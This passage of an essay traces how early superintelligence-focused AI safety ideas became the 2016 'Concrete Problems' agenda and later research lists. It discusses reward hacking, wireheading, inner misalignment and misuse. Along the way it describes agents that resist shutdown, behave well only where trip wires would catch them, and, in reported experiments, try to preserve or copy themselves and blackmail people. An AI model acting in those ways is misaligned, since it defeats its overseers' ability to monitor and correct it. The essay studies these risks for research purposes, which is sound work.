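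For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. They compared the words in the titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks they discuss. Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Safety papers concentrated on reinforcement learning, deliberate attacks on models and robustness. Reward tampering and unsafe exploration, both familiar from 2016, were still discussed almost entirely by safety researchers.

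The two groups also shared several subjects, including interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but asked different questions about them. For example, when the data change after training, safety researchers usually ask whether a system becomes less accurate, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. A lending program could make many more mistakes about one group of applicants while its overall accuracy stayed the same, so a researcher who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

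Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities may deal with each other: attacking each other, ignoring each other, coexisting in separate compartments, or working together on shared problems while being open about their disagreements. The 2016 arrangement, which listed fairness as a neighbouring subject, is closest to coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that coexistence keeps a coalition together, but warn that it lets problems that belong to both fields be neglected by both and leads researchers in each field to rediscover what those in the other already know. They recommend starting with shared problems.

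They also found that the two sets of papers had grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. The convergence may be real, but they caution that AI writing tools might be making all scientific prose more similar. One of the two authors did all the sorting, from titles and abstracts alone, and most of the safety papers came from a list of organisations and researchers that they had chosen. Their categories are therefore more reliable for identifying the topics each field discusses than for measuring how much it discusses them.

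The rivalry may be stronger among specialists than in the rest of the field. In the 2023 survey, some respondents saw the old definition of AI safety research, and others saw a version that added work on detecting and reducing bias. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many wanted more AI safety research, as they should have if most machine learning researchers strongly preferred one subject to the other.

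## Which assumptions were kept, changed and dropped

The early framing of AI safety assumed a machine far more capable than people, and a single agent that maximises a goal somebody wrote down. Most of the work of 2016 did not need such a capable machine, but nearly all of it kept the single maximising agent. Critics who still equated AI safety with human extinction in 2021 may have overlooked this newer research, or they may have noticed that it assumed much the same kind of machine.

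### Old problems in new forms

Five of the problems that researchers took up around 2016 have clear predecessors in the older literature, while distributional shift and safe exploration came from machine learning.

| Early notion | 2016 form | What stayed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation | Reward hacking | A system achieves its goal as written, in a way its designer would reject | Simple systems can do it, and the causes include software bugs and feedback loops |
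| Wireheading | Environmental embedding | An agent takes control of its own reward | A place among six sources of reward hacking, and experiments with delusion boxes |
| Low-impact agents | Side effects | Nobody can list every kind of damage, so the agent should change little | Penalties that researchers can compute and test in small environments |
| Value specification | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | The machine should serve wishes that nobody can write down in full | A game with exact rules, in which the machine learns from what a person does |
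| Self-preservation | The off-switch game | Almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to keep running | A condition under which the machine prefers to leave the switch alone |
| None (an existing topic in machine learning) | Distributional shift | Statistical methods for data that change | Confident mistakes as a source of accidents |
| None (an existing topic in machine learning) | Safe exploration | Methods for avoiding disasters while learning | A search for methods that suit deep neural networks and many kinds of danger |

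Reward hacking changed the most. Bostrom's perverse instantiations required a machine clever enough to find a solution nobody had thought of, but the category now also included simpler failures, such as an advertising program caught in a feedback loop. This let researchers study the problem in existing systems. It also grouped together failures that may have little in common except a badly chosen measure. Knowing how to prevent feedback loops in advertising, for example, may not help an engineer deal with an agent that deceives its supervisor.

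Wireheading changed the least. It still requires an agent capable enough to find and tamper with whatever computes its reward.

The problem of side effects had two precursors. Amodei and colleagues credited an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, who had asked for help with the mathematics in 2012. In a footnote they also mentioned the frame problem, a much older difficulty in AI about how to describe what an action leaves unchanged. A programmer who tells a robot that pushing a box moves the box must also tell it that the walls stay where they are. Similarly, the designer of a reward function has to specify everything the robot should leave alone.

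Amodei and colleagues found a sizable body of machine learning research on safe exploration and distributional shift, and devoted much of their discussion of those problems to reviewing it. They found less on side effects and reward hacking, and called their aim for those problems "more exploratory". The two groups of problems overlap. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces, every smile in the training data belonged to a person, so one could also call the failure distributional shift.

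### The case for translation

People, money and citations connect the two literatures. Amodei and colleagues thanked Toby Ord of Bostrom's institute, Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. But they also thanked Jeff Dean, Peter Norvig and Ian Goodfellow, who were known for mainstream research. Shared contacts show only where an idea came from, because a researcher can take a problem from Bostrom and find a version of it that depends on none of his other beliefs.

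Some of the proposed remedies are better evidence, because they make little sense except for a machine like the one in the early framing:

- In "adversarial blinding", engineers train an agent so that it cannot understand how its reward is generated. No learning system in 2016 had an understanding of this kind for engineers to remove.
- In "variable indifference", an agent maximises its reward but has no interest in changing the reward function or manipulating people. Amodei and colleagues imagined routing "the optimization pressure of powerful algorithms" around parts of the world. This closely resembles Armstrong's utility indifference, which he had proposed for agents that might interfere with their own shutdown.
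- Trip wires come with the warning that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" them. Such an agent would be behaving well only where it expected to be caught, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The paper hardly mentions superintelligence, but this proves little about what it was designed to address. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compared five earlier technical agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Two of the five came from MIRI, whose researchers certainly worried about it. Critch and Krueger suggested that most research relevant to human survival also applies to smaller problems, and that people use those problems to explain it concretely. If so, a paper can be designed around extreme risks without mentioning them.

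The problems also kept the same structure. In the early framing, a designer writes a goal, one agent pursues it as well as it can, and anything the goal leaves out is at risk. This also describes the office-cleaning robot and the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Russell's robot doesn't know its goal at the start, but it is still one agent maximising expected value for one person.

### The case for a break

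Much of the research would still be worth doing even if machines could never become much more intelligent than people. The boat would still have gone round in circles, agents would still exploit frozen reward models, and importance weighting would still fail when the new data differ too much from the old. Engineers would want to know all of this. The off-switch theorem would still be true but would matter less, because people could usually stop a less capable machine in some other way.

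The assumption that the machine is a maximising agent is harder to drop. Without it, there is no obvious reason to expect reward hacking or resistance to shutdown, and there is no objective to which a penalty for side effects could be added. Distributional shift is almost the same problem without the assumption, because a program that recognises names in text can fail on new documents without pursuing a goal. The new research therefore changed the early assumptions about how capable the machine is, but largely kept the assumption that it maximises something.

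Researchers also changed what they would accept as success. MIRI wanted systems that would eventually make zero significant mistakes. Amodei and colleagues thought reward hacking would be very difficult to solve fully and hoped their remedies could "ameliorate" it. For side effects, they hoped to prevent the harm "or at least bound" it. A partial remedy is useful if people can notice and correct the remaining failures, but it is of little use if a single failure could do irreversible harm.

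Some computer scientists were concerned about harmful agents before MIRI or Bostrom's institute existed, although few people had followed this up. That history also counts against the claim that machine learning researchers had merely borrowed these problems. Amodei and colleagues cited a proposal that Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had made more than 20 years earlier, that AI researchers should find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) quotes the pair's 1994 warning that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Etzioni later dismissed fears of superintelligence.

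The problems of 2016 mostly kept their older structure, but researchers could now test claims about them. Many of the results hold whether or not the early framing is true. Environmental embedding and the off-switch game are the closest to older problems simply restated in machine learning terms. Safe exploration and distributional shift are the clearest cases of separate research that was given a new name.

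### Rapid self-improvement

None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns a machine that improves itself. Good and Bostrom thought this possibility made the danger urgent, because such a machine could go from manageable to unstoppable before anyone had time to react.

Engineers can correct reward hacking as part of normal development only if the system stays roughly as capable as it was when they found the fault. Suppose they take three months to find and fix a problem. If the system's abilities double every year, it is about 19% more capable by the time they finish. If its abilities double every month, it is eight times as capable, and the fix may no longer work. Amodei's empirical feedback loop depends on slow progress, so leaving out the assumption of rapid improvement was a bet on gradual progress as well as a way to avoid speculation.

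By 2026 a slower version of the idea had returned. Casper and colleagues ask for ways to measure how much of AI research AI systems are doing themselves. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which could leave people unable to check the supervision. This could happen simply because companies delegate more of the work, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Goals that arise in training

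The classification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" implies that a system with the right objective and perfect beliefs will behave well. This assumes that a trained system adopts the objective as its own goal.

A robot trained with a correct reward function may still learn the wrong goal. Suppose that engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in the bin, and every bin in training is red. The robot may learn to put rubbish in bins or to put it in red containers, since both goals earn the same reward. It then moves to a building with a blue bin and a red postbox. If it learned the second goal, it puts the rubbish in the postbox. More accurate beliefs would not help, because the robot may already correctly identify the postbox. A better reward function would not help either, because nothing was wrong with the original.

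In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues named this kind of failure inner misalignment. The early framing had mostly overlooked it too, since Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does pursue the goal it was given. The new research had therefore inherited the assumption that a machine pursues the goal its designers wrote, and researchers kept it until they thought harder about what training does. MIRI came fairly close to identifying the problem with the story of the network that learned to measure brightness instead of recognising tanks, but that network was a classifier with a wrong rule, not an agent with a wrong goal.

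Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, included the problem in a list meant to revise and expand the 2016 list. They wrote that the written objective is not necessarily the one a system "operationally pursues". One of their explanations is that a system divides its task into smaller goals for its parts, which then put those goals first. Amodei and colleagues had noticed something like this in their footnote about sub-agents, but treated it as a feature of one training method. Hendrycks and colleagues also described "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that uses a credit card correctly to book a flight to the wrong city. In such errors the system keeps its skills but applies them to the wrong goal, unlike in an ordinary failure under distributional shift, where it becomes clumsy.

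### Several developers and several machines

The cleaning robot has one designer, and the Berkeley games mostly have one human and one robot. Critch and Krueger call this single/single delegation. They thought this arrangement would not last, because once one person can hand important work to a powerful system, other people will want a share of the control and competitors will want to copy the system. Even when two self-driving cars meet on a road, the encounter involves at least four parties, the cars and their passengers, and each car has to protect its own passenger without endangering the other car's.

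Systems can do harm together even if each one does what its owner wants. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, competing automated trading programs reacted to one another in the "flash crash" of May 2010 and wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Giving any one of those programs a better objective would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

Competition also affects how carefully companies build machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which accepted unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with a competitor. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. A list of technical problems is of limited use to a company too rushed to work on them. Raji and Dobbe make a related point about Uber's supervision of its test drivers.

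The older institutes had considered competition, and Armstrong and Bostrom had published a model of a race between AI developers. Researchers lost sight of competition when they turned the early framing into machine learning problems. A reward function belongs to one system, and basic reinforcement learning has one agent, so this description leaves out anything that happens between companies.

### Misuse

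Amodei and colleagues gave misuse one line in a list of related problems. In a footnote, they distinguished attacks on a learning system from attacks that use one, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website.

Misuse does not fit the definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because the system has the objective its user wants and does what the user expects. Making the system more obedient could make the result worse. A method that helps a machine learn what its user wants does not prevent harm if the user wants to rob a bank, so training a model to help can conflict with training it to refuse.

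Two of the paper's authors, Amodei and Steinhardt, soon took up the subject. They helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on forecasting and preventing such attacks. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned that companies or criminals might adapt language models for hacking, and noted that little research existed on deep learning for computer security. By July 2026 the footnote's "smart hacker" had become a larger practical concern than most of the paper's five main problems. Casper and colleagues put misuse first among the year's priorities and reported that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

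### Did the focus on reward delay work on language models?

A language model trained only to predict text does not fit the early framing well. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the words that come next. The model could in principle predict better if the world became more repetitive, but it doesn't act to make the world repetitive, and nothing in its training rewards doing so. It can still do harm, for instance by stating falsehoods fluently or helping somebody make a weapon.

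Some evidence suggests that researchers who thought in terms of reward were slow to study harms such as dishonesty and unexpected abilities. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) mentioned a language model only in passing, as a system that might produce offensive text with high confidence that the text was harmless. The paper acknowledged that other kinds of system were possible besides reinforcement learning and supervised learning, but its proposed experiments involved Atari games, a pole on a cart, vases and speech recognition. Five years later, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks et al., 2021) added honesty and unexpected abilities to the list of problems, noting that larger versions of GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it. The 2016 list was organised around objectives, which gave researchers no particular reason to look for abilities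 that nobody had asked for.

A later review suggests that this lasted some time. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) mapped the terms that occur together in 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through a search that ended on 1 November 2023. The terms formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. None was about language models, though ChatGPT had been available for eleven months when the search ended. However, peer review is slow, and much language model research first appeared as company reports or preprints, most of which the review left out.

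On the other side, no language model in 2016 was capable enough to need this kind of attention. OpenAI researchers, including Amodei and Christiano, adapted learning from human preferences to GPT-2 within months of its release in 2019, so work on reward-maximising agents gave them a tool they would otherwise have had to invent. Amodei also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020.

Developers now also reward language models for completing tasks, so reward hacking and side effects are more relevant to these models than they were in 2020. The researchers of 2016 were wrong about which kind of system would come first, but their assumptions fit the systems companies built later more closely.

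The focus on reward probably delayed academic safety research on falsehood and misuse, because these did not look like problems with an agent's objective. A delay at the laboratories building the models is much harder to argue for, since some of the same people were doing both kinds of work. Nobody can say how the subject would have developed if the 2016 paper had used a chatbot as its example instead of a cleaning robot.

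### Where the 2016 authors went next

Amodei and Olah left OpenAI, where both had gone after Google, and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Olah became best known for research on interpretability, which the 2016 paper had called transparency and mentioned only as a neighbouring topic. Christiano left OpenAI the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, before joining the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Schulman remained at OpenAI until 2024. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and he and Schulman helped write the 2021 agenda, which explicitly emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks".

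The authors' later work strongly suggests that they still cared about very capable machines when they wrote about a cleaning robot. This fits what Amodei said at the time, that his disagreement with people worried about superintelligence was mostly about tactics. But the later work doesn't show that the five problems depended on that concern, since people can use a result without sharing the researcher's motive.

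### Later agendas

Every major list still included the problem of wrong objectives. Critch and Krueger included preference learning among their 29 research directions, and Hendrycks and colleagues listed "proxy gaming", with the boat race as an example. Casper and colleagues, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, discussed reward hacking, unintended side effects and assistance games together. They also covered robustness in unfamiliar conditions and scalable oversight. Russell was on the steering committee, which may help explain why assistance games were included.

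Critch and Krueger wrote openly about human extinction, but they replaced the premise of superintelligence with "prepotence", a name for the minimal properties that would let an AI system cause an irreversible loss of human control. A system might have these properties without matching people at everything. They also avoided relying on the idea that an AI system is an agent with beliefs and desires. They agreed with Amodei and his co-authors that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. Critch had worked on MIRI's second agenda, so he had moved some way from the early framing in his own research while keeping its central fear.

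Critch and Krueger also questioned whether present-day research will transfer to later machines. They thought many solutions might, but warned that a technique that works on current systems and fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had mostly presented general methods as useful now and probably useful later.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give the broadest support for the view that the field left its early framing behind. They sorted the papers they reviewed by the risk each addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples, and the smallest concerned what they called undesirable behaviour, including self-modification, wireheading and agents that resist correction. They concluded that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as the testing of aircraft, medicines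 and power stations. The number of papers grew after 2016, though they attribute this partly to the spread of deep learning.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search method accounts for some of this result. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a statistician who makes a classifier robust to outliers will use one of those words whatever her views on AI safety. They did exclude papers that gave no safety motive, but they also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. They also count misaligned goals, including those that lead to wireheading, as a lack of control, so some older concerns appear under other headings. The review is good evidence that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with superintelligence, but weak evidence about how much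 of the research that grew out of the early framing has dropped its assumptions.

In 2026, the assumption that machines maximise a written goal is in doubt. Casper and colleagues report that most alignment research now aims only to make AI behave as its developers intend, because scientists do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, "if any". Yet their report also describes experiments in which models tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves elsewhere or blackmail people, and it cites Omohundro among its sources on sabotage. Omohundro had predicted that a system would try to preserve itself because doing so helps it pursue its goal. Researchers have now seen similar behaviour in systems that may not have a stable goal.

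This does not prove him right about the cause. The behaviour appeared under specific experimental conditions, and a language model might also have learned it from human stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Casper and colleagues treat such results as possible early warnings, but caution that tests of particular abilities do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

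Casper and colleagues also reject the assumption that it is an advantage for safety research to be useful for other purposes, which had helped make the field attractive to machine learning researchers. In 2016, Amodei and his co-authors had cited this wider usefulness in favour of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", in which researchers use safety to justify work that brings no net benefit to it. Their example is scalable oversight, since a better way to supervise powerful systems can also help a company build systems too powerful for people to monitor.
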